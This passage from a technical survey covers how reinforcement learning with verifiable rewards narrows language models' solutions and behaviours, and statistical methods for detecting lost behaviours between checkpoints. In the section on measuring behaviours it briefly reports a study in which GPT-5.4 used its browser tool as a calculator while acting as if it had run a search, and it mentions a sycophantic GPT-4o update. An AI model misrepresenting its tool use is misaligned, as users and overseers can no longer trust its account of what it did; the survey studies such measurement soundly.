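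The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so a gain of 19 points is about six problems. Drawing the 64 attempts from all eight checkpoints also helps without an answer key, because it made the most common answer more accurate by 7 or 8 points on each test. This requires storing the checkpoints and running several of them.

### Why rewarding correct answers can make some problems harder

RLVR can make some problems harder for a model even though it never rewards failure. Liu explains these losses by assuming that the model shares strategies across problems, so a change in how often it uses one strategy affects every problem. Wu and colleagues prove that the losses cannot occur in an idealized version of the training in which the model treats each problem separately. Every correct response to a problem then becomes more likely by the same factor, so pass@k cannot fall.

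Suppose a model has two strategies, algebra and drawing a diagram. Algebra always works on 90% of the problems and never works on the other 10%, which only a diagram can solve. At first, the model uses each strategy half the time, whatever the problem. Algebra earns rewards more often, so training makes the model use it more, in this example 90% of the time.

| | Before training | After training |
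|---|---|---|
| Success on algebra problems | 50% | 90% |
| Success on diagram problems | 50% | 10% |
| Pass@1 | 50% | 82% |
| Pass@4 | 93.8% | 93.4% |
| Pass@8 | 99.6% | 95.7% |

Accuracy rises by 32 percentage points, but the trained model is only a fifth as likely as the original to solve the diagram problems on a given attempt. The original model scores higher when both get four or more attempts.

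Liu's "no free lunch" theorem generalizes the example. It assumes exclusivity, meaning that each strategy is the only one that can solve some of the problems. The strategies' shares add up to 1, so if one rises, another must fall, making the problems that depend on the falling strategy harder. Average accuracy therefore cannot rise without lowering the success rate on at least one problem.

It is not enough for each strategy to be the best one for some problem. Liu gives a counterexample with three problems and three strategies, where the entries are success rates:

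| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 100% | 90% | 96% |
| Problem 2 | 90% | 100% | 96% |
| Problem 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Each strategy is the best for one problem. Suppose training lowers the share of strategy 1 by 6 percentage points and that of strategy 2 by 4, and raises the share of strategy 3 by 10. Success on problem 1 doesn't change, because using strategies 1 and 2 less lowers it by 6 and 3.6 percentage points, and using strategy 3 more raises it by 9.6. Success on problem 2 rises by 0.2 percentage points and on problem 3 by 5. A score for solved problems would show only improvement, even though two of the three strategies have become rarer.

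The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the pass@k curves cross. To guarantee a crossing, Liu adds the condition that only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest problems. Without this condition, the losses may occur on problems that the model still solves comfortably.

Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen what a model can solve, which is stronger than the theorem supports. The theorem assumes that each strategy's success rate on each problem is fixed, so the model can change how often it draws diagrams but can't get better at drawing them. It also assumes that the model uses the same mix of strategies for every problem, while a real language model can draw diagrams more often on geometry problems. The more a model adapts its strategy to the problem, the less algebra and diagrams compete. The theorem explains well how losses can arise, but it doesn't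 rule out ProRL's lead on boxnet, because ProRL may have become better at carrying out its plans.

### Solved problems with fewer solutions

A model could solve exactly the same questions before and after training but solve them in different ways. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) measures this with ModeBench, a set of problems with several correct solutions. The program that checks an answer either marks it wrong or identifies which solution it is, so telling solutions apart doesn't require an AI judge or an embedding.

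ModeBench has five kinds of task, each with 384 training problems and 128 test problems per difficulty level:

| Task | What counts as a distinct solution |
|---|---|
| Color a graph so that connected points differ | The coloring |
| Reach a target number with given numbers (Countdown) | The calculation, ignoring the order of terms in sums and products |
| Write a Python function that returns a factor of each of several numbers | The list of factors returned |
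| Solve an equation by choosing steps from a menu | The sequence of intermediate equations |
| Plan a meal within dietary limits | The set of ingredients |

Some of these definitions would matter more to people than others. One Python problem asks for one factor each of 18, 82, 91 and 93, excluding 1 and the number itself. There are four choices for 18 and two for each of the others, so the problem has 32 solutions. Few people would care whether a program returned 2 or 41 for 82, but a different set of ingredients could matter a great deal to someone who has no eggs.

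An obvious way to measure the variety of solutions is to draw K answers and count the distinct correct ones. But if P is the probability that an answer is correct, and q₁, q₂, … are the shares of the different solutions among correct answers, the expected count is

distinct@K = Σ [1 − (1 − P·qᵢ)^K]

This rises with P, as pass@K does, so a model can score higher just by answering correctly more often. In the following example, a problem has two solutions and K is 8.

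| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a correct answer | 10% | 80% |
| Split between the two solutions | 50–50 | 97–3 |
| Pass@8 | .57 | 1.00 |
| Distinct@8 | .67 | 1.18 |
| Rate of the rarer solution | 5% | 2.4% |

Both scores improve while the rarer solution loses half its frequency. d'Aliberti and colleagues remove the influence of accuracy by considering only pairs of correct answers. The probability that two independent answers are both correct is P². The probability that both are correct and contain the same solution is Σ(P·qᵢ)², or P²·Σqᵢ². Dividing the second by the first cancels P², so the probability that two correct answers contain different solutions is

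pairwise correct-mode diversity = 1 − Σ qᵢ²

In the example, it falls from .50 to .06. The estimate is the fraction of pairs of correct answers that contain different solutions. If nᵢ of the n correct answers to a problem contain solution i, this fraction is 1 − Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

With this measure, d'Aliberti and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-3B before and after training with three RLVR methods on each of the five tasks. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The largest loss was in Python, where the model initially solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, it solved as few as 22 in more than one way.

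The measure improves on pass@k and distinct@K for this purpose, but it is also a total. It applies the pairwise difference G to correct answers, so it cannot show which solution has become rare. When results are averaged over problems, a gain on one problem can also offset a loss on another. The average includes only problems that the model answers correctly at least twice, so the averages before and after training may cover somewhat different problems. The checking program records the identity of every solution, so researchers could publish each solution's share alongside the average.

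More attempts recovered few of the missing solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, 512 attempts at each of 32 problems per task at three difficulty levels. In Python, it found between one and four solutions per problem on average, less than 2% of those available. In a separate test with eight attempts at each of 128 graph-coloring problems, all 1,024 answers were correct, but 95.1% of the pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. These figures measure how concentrated the finished model's answers are, but without an earlier version to compare, they can't show how the answers became so concentrated. Combining answers from two different models covered more solutions than either model alone, because different models tend to produce different solutions.

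### Countdown, where a solver can list every solution

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, asked what happens to the solutions that stop appearing. They used Countdown because a program can list all the valid solutions to each problem. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and examined public checkpoints from a GRPO run on the instruction-tuned version. For each problem, they sampled 320 attempts and calculated the share of its valid solutions that appeared.

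| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Share of valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

In the PPO run, accuracy rose more than fivefold after step 50, while the share of solutions found fell by two thirds. The base model wrote fewer than 3% of its answers in a valid format, so it found even fewer solutions than the final model. The share of solutions found therefore rose early in training before it fell, and comparing only the base and final models would show a small gain.

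Part of the decline came from problems that the model could no longer solve. Of the 91 problems it solved at step 50, 33 (36%) went unsolved at step 275, even with 2,048 attempts each. On the 58 problems it solved at both steps, the share of solutions found also fell, from 56.4% to 28.6%.

A solution can disappear because the model no longer starts it or because it can no longer finish it. Zhou and Li separated these possibilities by grouping solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and the first operation. For an opening b,

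P(solve with b) = P(start with b) · P(finish correctly, having started with b)

They then gave the model openings to continue from, such as "Let me try: 4 *". Without an opening, the final PPO model produced a valid solution from the chosen group 1.8% of the time. With one, it did so 21.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the step-50 model given the same kind of help. For 28 openings that had appeared at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275, the final model finished correctly 52.9% of the time when given the opening. Evidently, it could still complete these solutions but no longer started them on its own.

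Finishing a solution from a supplied opening is easier on Countdown than on most tasks, because only a few steps remain. Zhou and Li ran a similar test on longer mathematics problems, supplying first calculations that the base model had used and the trained model had not. The trained model then reached a correct solution 85.0% of the time on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH500. On Countdown, the rise from 11.3% to 21.2% with supplied openings also shows that training improved the later steps, a change that Liu's fixed success rates do not allow for.

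One GSM8K problem shows the loss of a recognizable method. Henry means to bake twice as many cookies as last year, bakes 15 more than he intended, drops 5 and has 110 left. How many did he bake last year? A solver can work backward, from 110 to 115 to 100 to 50, or call last year's number x and solve an equation. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model worked backward in 10 of 64 attempts. After RLVR, it worked backward in none of 64, and 53 of its attempts used the same equation. Pass@64 was 1 both before and after RLVR, so it could not reflect the change. Zhou and Li chose this example to illustrate their findings, so it doesn't show how often such losses occur.

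By contrast, Olmo 3 worked backward on the same problem in only 1 of 64 attempts after supervised fine-tuning, but in 8 after preference training and 6 after reinforcement learning. On six mathematics tests, reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 50.8% to 61.3% and its pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%, while the entropy of its first calculation fell only from 1.27 to 1.14. The Qwen model trained directly with RLVR gained 13 points of accuracy, but its pass@64 barely changed and its first-calculation entropy fell from 1.06 to 0.74. The two model families differ in much more than the order of their training stages, so the comparison cannot show which difference preserved Olmo 3's variety.

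### Keeping more than one solution

In Zhou and Li's Countdown experiments, asking for a different method did little to bring back methods that the final PPO model could still complete but no longer started. On 100 problems with 64 attempts each, the model found 11.1% of solutions without the request and 12.5% with it. Taking half the attempts from the step-50 checkpoint raised the share to 21.1% but lowered accuracy from 27.8% to 16.1%. A better compromise was to blend some of the final model's later layers with those from step 50, which raised the share to 15.2% without reducing accuracy.

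Zhou and Li fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Qwen model on several solutions per problem, listed by their solver. The fine-tuned model found 70.9% of the valid solutions to the test problems, compared with 26.8% for the final GRPO checkpoint, but its accuracy was lower, at 33.3% against 42.9%. When trained on one solution per problem, the model found 47.1% of the valid solutions, and with eight it found 76.6%.

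d'Aliberti and colleagues let the model supply the examples itself. When it first finds a new correct solution to a training problem, their method stores that answer, and later training keeps returning to the stored answers. If B is the set of stored answers to a problem, the additional training loss is

replay loss = −(1/|B|) · Σ ln π(y) / length(y)

where |B| is the number of stored answers, the sum runs over those answers, and π(y) is the model's probability of writing answer y. Each solution is stored once and has equal weight, so one that the model found a single time gets as much practice as one it found a thousand times. This counteracts a feedback loop in ordinary RLVR. All correct solutions earn the same reward, but the model can only learn from those it happens to produce, so a solution that starts slightly ahead appears more often, gets more reinforcement and pulls further ahead.

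Replay improved both accuracy and variety. Averaged over the five tasks, adding replay to MaxRL, an RLVR method, gave the smallest Qwen2.5 model a pass@8 score 90% higher than Dr. GRPO's and 1.9 times as many effective solutions. The test problems had no stored answers, so the model was not just reciting stored answers. On graph coloring, weighting all stored solutions equally recovered about 0.6 more solutions per problem than weighting each by how often the model had found it.

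d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested whether the variety was useful. They took eight answers to a problem, ruled out one option, such as an ingredient or a color, and checked whether any of the eight still worked. On all five tasks, models trained with replay were more likely to have a valid alternative.

The usual safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model, did better than replay on Python and meal planning, where the original model's outputs were already varied. Replay can keep only the solutions that the model finds during training, so it misses rare ones that never turn up. Zhou and Li's fine-tuning avoids this problem, but it needs a solver that can list the solutions in advance.

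## How to measure each behavior separately

On Countdown, a program can list every solution a model might lose, but nobody has such a list for an assistant's replies. A team that wants to protect useful behaviors therefore has to name some in advance, count each one before and after training, and then search for losses among the behaviors it did not name.

The closest published example is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study. The researchers took recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, which gave a separate predicted rate for each kind. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts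 as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. They attribute this 21-fold error mainly to differences between the test setup and ChatGPT.

### Comparing two checkpoints

The OpenAI study counted unwanted behaviors, but the same approach works for wanted ones. A team comparing a model before and after training could proceed as follows:

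1. List the behaviors to keep. For each one, collect prompts where it would be the right response and others where it would not.
2. Give both models the same prompts, instructions, tools and sampling settings, and decide beforehand how many responses to draw.
3. Write a rule for recognizing each behavior, mix the two models' responses together, and label them without knowing which model wrote which.
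4. Report each behavior's old rate, its new rate and the ratio of new to old, with the lowest ratio next to the average.

Without prompts where the behavior would be wrong, a model that asked clarifying questions everywhere would get a perfect score.

Suppose each model writes one reply to each of 3,000 ordinary requests, and the team has listed four behaviors.

| Behavior | Old model | New model | Ratio |
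|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a clarifying question | 30 (1.0%) | 3 (0.1%) | .11 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 240 (8.0%) | 270 (9.0%) | 1.12 |
| Corrects a false assumption | 90 (3.0%) | 108 (3.6%) | 1.20 |
| Declines to guess | 60 (2.0%) | 78 (2.6%) | 1.30 |
| Total sightings | 420 | 459 | 1.09 |

The total has risen by 9%, and the four ratios average .93, which looks harmless. Only the lowest ratio shows that clarifying questions have nearly disappeared.

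The ratio for clarifying questions is .11 instead of .10 because it uses an adjustment from Williams and colleagues. They estimate the rate of a behavior that appears in K of N responses as (K + ½)/(N + 1). This keeps the ratio finite when the old model never shows the behavior. It also keeps a count of zero from being read as proof of complete loss. If the new model had asked no clarifying questions, the ratio would have been .016.

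Overall rates depend on the mix of requests. If only 150 of the 3,000 requests were ambiguous, and all the questions came in reply to those, the share of ambiguous requests that got a question fell from 20% to 2%. A team should report this share too, since most users would not want a question in reply to a clear request.

### How many responses are enough

If a behavior occurs at rate p, the chance that it never appears in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so if the behavior never appears, its rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A behavior that is absent from 300 responses could still have a rate of 1%. Diversity studies commonly sample 16 responses per prompt, and a behavior that is absent from all 16 could still have a rate of 17% on that prompt.

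The same calculation shows that a 95% chance of seeing a behavior at least once requires 299 responses if the behavior occurs in 1% of responses, and 2,995 if it occurs in 0.1%.

Showing that a behavior has declined usually takes more. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the 5% significance level, each model needs about

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Old rate | New rate | Responses per model |
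|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 44 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 10,650 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 7,850 |

The formula is an approximation. An exact test with 1,050 responses per model has about a 78% chance of detecting the fall from 1% to 0.1%.

Detecting the loss of a behavior takes far fewer prompts when those prompts tend to elicit it. In the example, clarifying questions fell from 1% to 0.1% of all replies and from 20% to 2% of replies to ambiguous requests. A team could detect that loss with 1,050 ordinary requests or with 44 ambiguous ones.

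These numbers assume that responses are independent, which responses to the same prompt are not. A prompt that draws a clarifying question once will probably do so again. If there are m responses per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt, then

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If we sample 30 responses to each of 100 prompts, and responses to the same prompt have a correlation of .1, the 3,000 responses are equivalent to about 770 independent ones. In the extreme case, where each prompt either always or never produces the behavior, they are equivalent to only 100. If the behavior never appeared, the upper bound on its rate would then be 3%, instead of the 0.1% that 3,000 independent responses would give. For estimating an overall rate, one response to each of many prompts is usually better than many responses to a few prompts.

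Error margins should reflect this grouping. The usual method is the bootstrap, which recalculates a result on many random resamples of the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which measures how often different reviews of a scientific paper make similar points, resamples its 82 papers instead of the individual pairs of points. A team measuring behaviors can likewise resample prompts, keeping all the responses to each one together.

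Because both models answer the same prompts, the team can also compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose both models ask a clarifying question on 2 prompts, only the old model asks on 28, and only the new model asks on 1. If training had made no difference, each of the 29 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least this uneven would then be 2 × (1 + 29)/2²⁹, or about one in nine million. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, which applies when each model gives one response per prompt.

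Testing many behaviors produces false alarms. With 20 unchanged behaviors, each tested separately at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance of at least one apparent change. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported changes. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the ith p-value is at most i × .05/20, and reports the first i changes. If the four smallest p-values are .0001, .004, .006 and .03, their limits are .0025, .005, .0075 and .01, so it reports the first three changes, provided none of the other 16 p-values meets its limit.

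The lowest ratio on a long list also needs checking. If 20 unchanged behaviors each appear three times per sample on average, there is a 64% chance that at least one will not appear in the new sample at all. The team should measure the apparent loss again on fresh prompts before acting on it.

### When the labels are wrong

All of this assumes correct labels. In practice, a language model often does the labeling, and its mistakes can hide the loss of a rare behavior. If θ is the true rate, r is the share of true cases that the labeler finds, and f is the share of other responses that it wrongly flags, then

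measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ)

If the labeler finds every true case but wrongly flags 1% of the other responses, a behavior that falls from 0.1% to zero will appear to fall from 1.1% to 1.0%. The complete loss looks like a decline of less than a tenth, and detecting it takes about 166,000 responses per model, compared with 7,850 if the labeler made no errors.

Even a much better labeler has this problem. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest measures the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. They calculate that if 0.1% of items break the rules and the labeler wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of all flagged items are false positives.

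The standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, solves the equation for the true rate:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends an equivalent formula for correcting accuracy scores. The formula uses the labeler's error rates, estimated from a calibration set, a sample with known correct labels. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction once false positives reach about a tenth of the measured rate.

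For rare behaviors, the result depends heavily on f, which is hard to estimate precisely. If people check 1,000 responses that lack the behavior and find that the labeler flagged 10 of them, the 95% interval for f runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. A measured rate of 1.1% is then consistent with any true rate from zero to about 0.6%. The correction can also give a negative rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* replaces negative results with zero, which happens whenever its measured rate is below 3.2%. A corrected rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that a behavior has disappeared.

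The correction also fails when the labeler misses everything, because no formula can then recover the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested a language-model judge that found only about a fifth of the kinds of defects in an assistant's conversations. In one set of conversations, the judge reported none.

When two models are compared, the labeler may also recognize the behavior better in one model's responses than in the other's. Suppose the old model asks "Which museum do you mean?" and the new one writes "Let me know which museum." A labeler that looks for question marks would report a loss that never happened. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this problem in judges that mark answers right or wrong. The quality of a judge is J = r − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. One judge of biology answers had a J of .38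 for one model and .09 for the other. Using one model's calibration to correct both could make the more accurate model appear worse with high confidence. Fiedler recommends checking J separately for each model.

Rare behaviors produce few positives to check. At a measured rate of 1.1%, a labeler flags about 33 of 3,000 responses, and a person can read all 33 in about an hour. This removes the false positives but does not find cases the labeler missed, so the person should also read a random sample of the unflagged responses, ideally from prompts where the behavior was most likely.

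### Unseen, suppressed or gone

Suppose careful labeling finds no clarifying questions in 3,000 responses from the new model. The model may still ask them, but too rarely to appear in the sample, at a rate of up to 0.1%. Training may have suppressed the behavior, so that the model almost never asks them unprompted but still can with some help. Or the model may no longer be able to ask them.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, separated suppression from deeper forgetting. They trained small language models on an artificial language with known grammar rules. Each sequence starts as one symbol, and at each of four levels, rules replace every symbol with two, which gives 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable replacements. Once the models had learned all six, the researchers deleted three for each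 symbol and continued training only on sequences built with the other three.

The deleted rules initially accounted for half of the choices in the models' output, but this share soon fell to nearly zero. Rules for neighboring tokens disappeared first. The time needed to suppress a rule grew roughly as 3^(ℓ/2), where ℓ is the rule's level, so suppression took about five times as long at the top level as at the bottom.

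The models' internal representations, the patterns of numbers they compute while reading, changed much later than their output. The researchers took sequences built from the remaining rules and replaced part of each with a version that had the same meaning but used a deleted rule. Long after the models had stopped producing the deleted rules, they still represented both versions almost identically. They could also still use a deleted rule in the input to predict what came next. Both abilities declined only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

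The two changes appear to have different causes. The time to suppression was inversely proportional to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, as expected if the updates consistently pushed in one direction. The time to internal forgetting was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate, as expected from random drift. Cutting the learning rate to a third would therefore make suppression take three times as long and internal forgetting nine times as long. A penalty for moving away from the original weights slowed or prevented the internal forgetting but did not change the early suppression.

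Luo and colleagues found the same order in a model trained on English and French and then only on English. The model largely stopped writing French long before step 100, but its internal representations of French deteriorated only after about that step. It recovered immediately when the researchers reintroduced French text before the deterioration, but relearned French much less readily when they reintroduced it afterward.

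These were small models trained with supervised fine-tuning, and the pattern appeared only in some cases in code-writing models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The study did not test reinforcement learning, but Zhou and Li's Countdown model provides similar evidence, since it could finish solutions that it no longer started.

A team can test for suppression by asking for the behavior directly, supplying the first few words, or briefly retraining the model on examples. Retraining needs a control, such as a similar model that never showed the behavior, because a few examples might teach it from scratch. If the behavior returns with little help, that suggests suppression, but failure does not prove that the ability is gone, since another prompt might bring it out. Whether the behavior is suppressed or lost hardly matters to someone who needed a clarifying question and did not get one, but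 it affects how much work the developer must do to restore it. In the French experiment, restoring the behavior took much less work early on.

### Behaviors that nobody listed

The main objection to counting listed behaviors is that nobody can list them all, and the count won't detect changes in behaviors that people forgot to list. For example, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o.

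In a narrow field, a short list of categories can cover nearly all behaviors. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) examined research agents that repeatedly edit the code for training or prompting a language model and keep the edits that improve a test score. The researchers grouped 187 descriptions of edits from other systems by mechanism, such as changes to the optimizer, the model's architecture or the data. Nine categories covered 96.4% of these edits. The researchers finalized the list before running their own experiments. A keyword-based program sorted the new edits into these categories and agreed well with human labelers (κ = .81).

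On one task, the average textual difference between edits stayed about the same for 300 rounds, while the entropy of the mechanisms fell from 1.76 to 1.18 nats, equivalent to a drop from 5.8 to 3.3 effective mechanisms. The agent was still changing different lines of code, but increasingly for the same purpose. He and colleagues repeated the calculation with lists of 4 and 17 categories and with random regroupings. Entropy fell every time, so the result did not depend on their choice of categories. Identifying which mechanisms disappeared requires looking at the labels as well as the entropy. On another task, 74% of the edits accepted by round 200 adjusted the optimizer or the learning-rate schedule.

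Replies to the public are much harder to cover with nine categories, but a team can search for unlisted changes by comparing the two models' responses to the same prompts. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, did this with two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 1,000 prompts from real conversations. A language model described the differences within each pair of responses, grouped the ones that recurred, and turned each group into a hypothesis. A judge then tested the hypotheses on 500 other prompts. One hypothesis was that the newer version used more tables, and a direct count confirmed a rise from 0.7% to 13.9%. The comparison also reveals declines, such as a conversational style becoming less common after the update.

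The method can easily miss real differences. Kempf and colleagues also tested a model trained to assume that its user is a woman, and the comparison didn't detect that assumption because it rarely showed in responses to those prompts. They acknowledge that they cannot tell how many real differences go undetected.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, put more weight on avoiding false discoveries. They group prompts by topic and have a language model propose one difference per group, usually from 20 pairs of responses. Another language model must then use that description to tell the two models' responses apart on unseen prompts. All responses to one prompt stay on the same side of the split, and a Benjamini–Hochberg correction accounts for the number of hypotheses. Each hypothesis costs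 about nine cents on average.

Their results depended heavily on the prompts. When they compared a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books with the original, they found no confirmed differences using 135 groups of statements about personality and values, but about ten using 50 groups of sentence-completion prompts. On the completion prompts, the retrained model more often left blanks or gave vague or incorrect answers, including on subjects unrelated to Harry Potter.

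Such searches are most likely to miss rare behaviors. A behavior that occurs in 1% of a model's responses has only an 18% chance of appearing in a sample of 20. Pope and colleagues warn that their method may miss rare failures because it examines typical responses.

Other methods look beyond the sampled responses. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares how easily two models generate the same text and finds narrow contexts where one does better, such as "were" in "if you were". This could reveal a wording that has become less likely but still appears in samples. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the models' internal features to look for "unknown unknowns", and presents its findings as leads that need testing by other means.

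A team can also estimate how much of a model's output it has not yet seen. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains the Good–Turing estimate, which is simply the share of samples whose kind appears exactly once. If a team sorts 3,000 responses into kinds and 60 of those kinds appear once, the estimated chance that the next response will be of a new kind is 60/3,000, or 2%. The guaranteed margin of error is wide. With 95% confidence, the error is at most

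1/N + 2.42 √(ln 80 / N)

which is about 9 percentage points for 3,000 responses. A guarantee of one point would take more than 250,000, although the estimate is often closer than the guarantee.

The estimate measures how much is unseen but doesn't identify what is unseen. Two models can both have an unseen share of 2% even if only one still asks clarifying questions. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed version to estimate how many facts, such as theorems, a language model could produce but hasn't yet, and that number doesn't identify the missing facts either.

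### Rates too low to count

When a listed behavior is too rare to count, a team can estimate its probability instead. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability p that each prompt produces a given behavior and convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p). They fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, and extend the line to larger numbers of prompts. Using 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

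The highest probability on any prompt makes sense to forecast for dangerous behaviors, where one case may be too many. It is a poor measure of a wanted behavior, since a model that asks a clarifying question on only one ambiguous request in 10,000 has effectively stopped asking. For wanted behaviors, the underlying probabilities are more useful. A team with access to token probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular reply without sampling. A fall in the probability of "Which museum do you mean?" from one in a thousand to one in a million would be obvious, even though a few hundred samples would probably contain no such reply from either model. However, the calculation covers only that wording.

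Importance sampling can cover many wordings at once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws responses from a version of the model altered to make harmful outputs more common, then reweights them to estimate the original model's rate. For a behavior that has declined, the old model could supply the responses:

new rate ≈ average of b(y) · π_new(y) / π_old(y) over the old model's responses

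Here b(y) is 1 if response y shows the behavior and 0 otherwise, and the two π terms are each model's probability of producing y. If 1% of the old model's responses contain a clarifying question, and the new model is one fiftieth as likely to write each of those responses, the estimated new rate is 0.02%. With long responses, a few very large weights can dominate the average and make it unreliable. The estimate can also be too low if the new model asks clarifying questions in ways that the old one almost never did.

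*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no access to probabilities. It keeps the prompts that produce the most extreme responses, generates similar prompts, and repeats. Multiplying the shares kept at each step gives an estimate of how likely the extreme behavior is. For example, three steps that each keep a tenth would imply a probability of one in a thousand. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate how often models write extremely long responses. The method only works for behaviors that vary by degree, as length does. Because the prompts are artificial strings of tokens, Eshra and colleagues advise against reading the results as rates in ordinary use.

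### Choosing measurements

Diversity scores take little effort, so a team can calculate one at every checkpoint and save the more demanding measurements for versions it might release.

| Measurement | Loss it exposes | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, pairwise difference or Vendi score | General narrowing | Low; a modest sample and a sorting rule or encoder | Which behavior is missing; losses offset by new variety |
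| Recall or coverage | Missing parts of a reference set | Thousands of samples and a suitable reference | Small groups; anything absent from the reference |
| Class accuracy or object counts for images | Particular missing classes or objects | Labels plus a trained classifier or segmentation network | Features without labels |
| Pass@k | Fewer problems solved with many attempts | Up to thousands of attempts per problem | Gains and losses that cancel; lost methods |
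| Question-by-question retention | Particular problems no longer solved | The same attempts, with results saved for each question | Lost methods on problems still solved |
| Shares of distinct correct solutions | Particular solutions that have become rare | A checker that identifies each solution | Tasks without such a checker |
| Behavior rates and their lowest ratio | Decline of a listed behavior | About 1,050 responses per model for a fall from 1% to 0.1% | Unlisted behaviors; labeling errors |
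| Comparison of old and new responses | Unlisted changes that recur | About 1,000 prompts and several rounds of labeling | Rare behaviors; situations missing from the prompts |
| Good–Turing estimate | None directly; it estimates the share of output still unseen | A large sample sorted into kinds | What the unseen kinds are |
| Response probabilities or importance sampling | Declines too small to count | Access to both models' token probabilities | Wordings outside the test set or the old model's samples |
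| Requests, supplied openings or brief retraining | Whether an unseen behavior is only suppressed | Extra experiments, and access to the weights for retraining | Abilities that only some other prompt would bring out |
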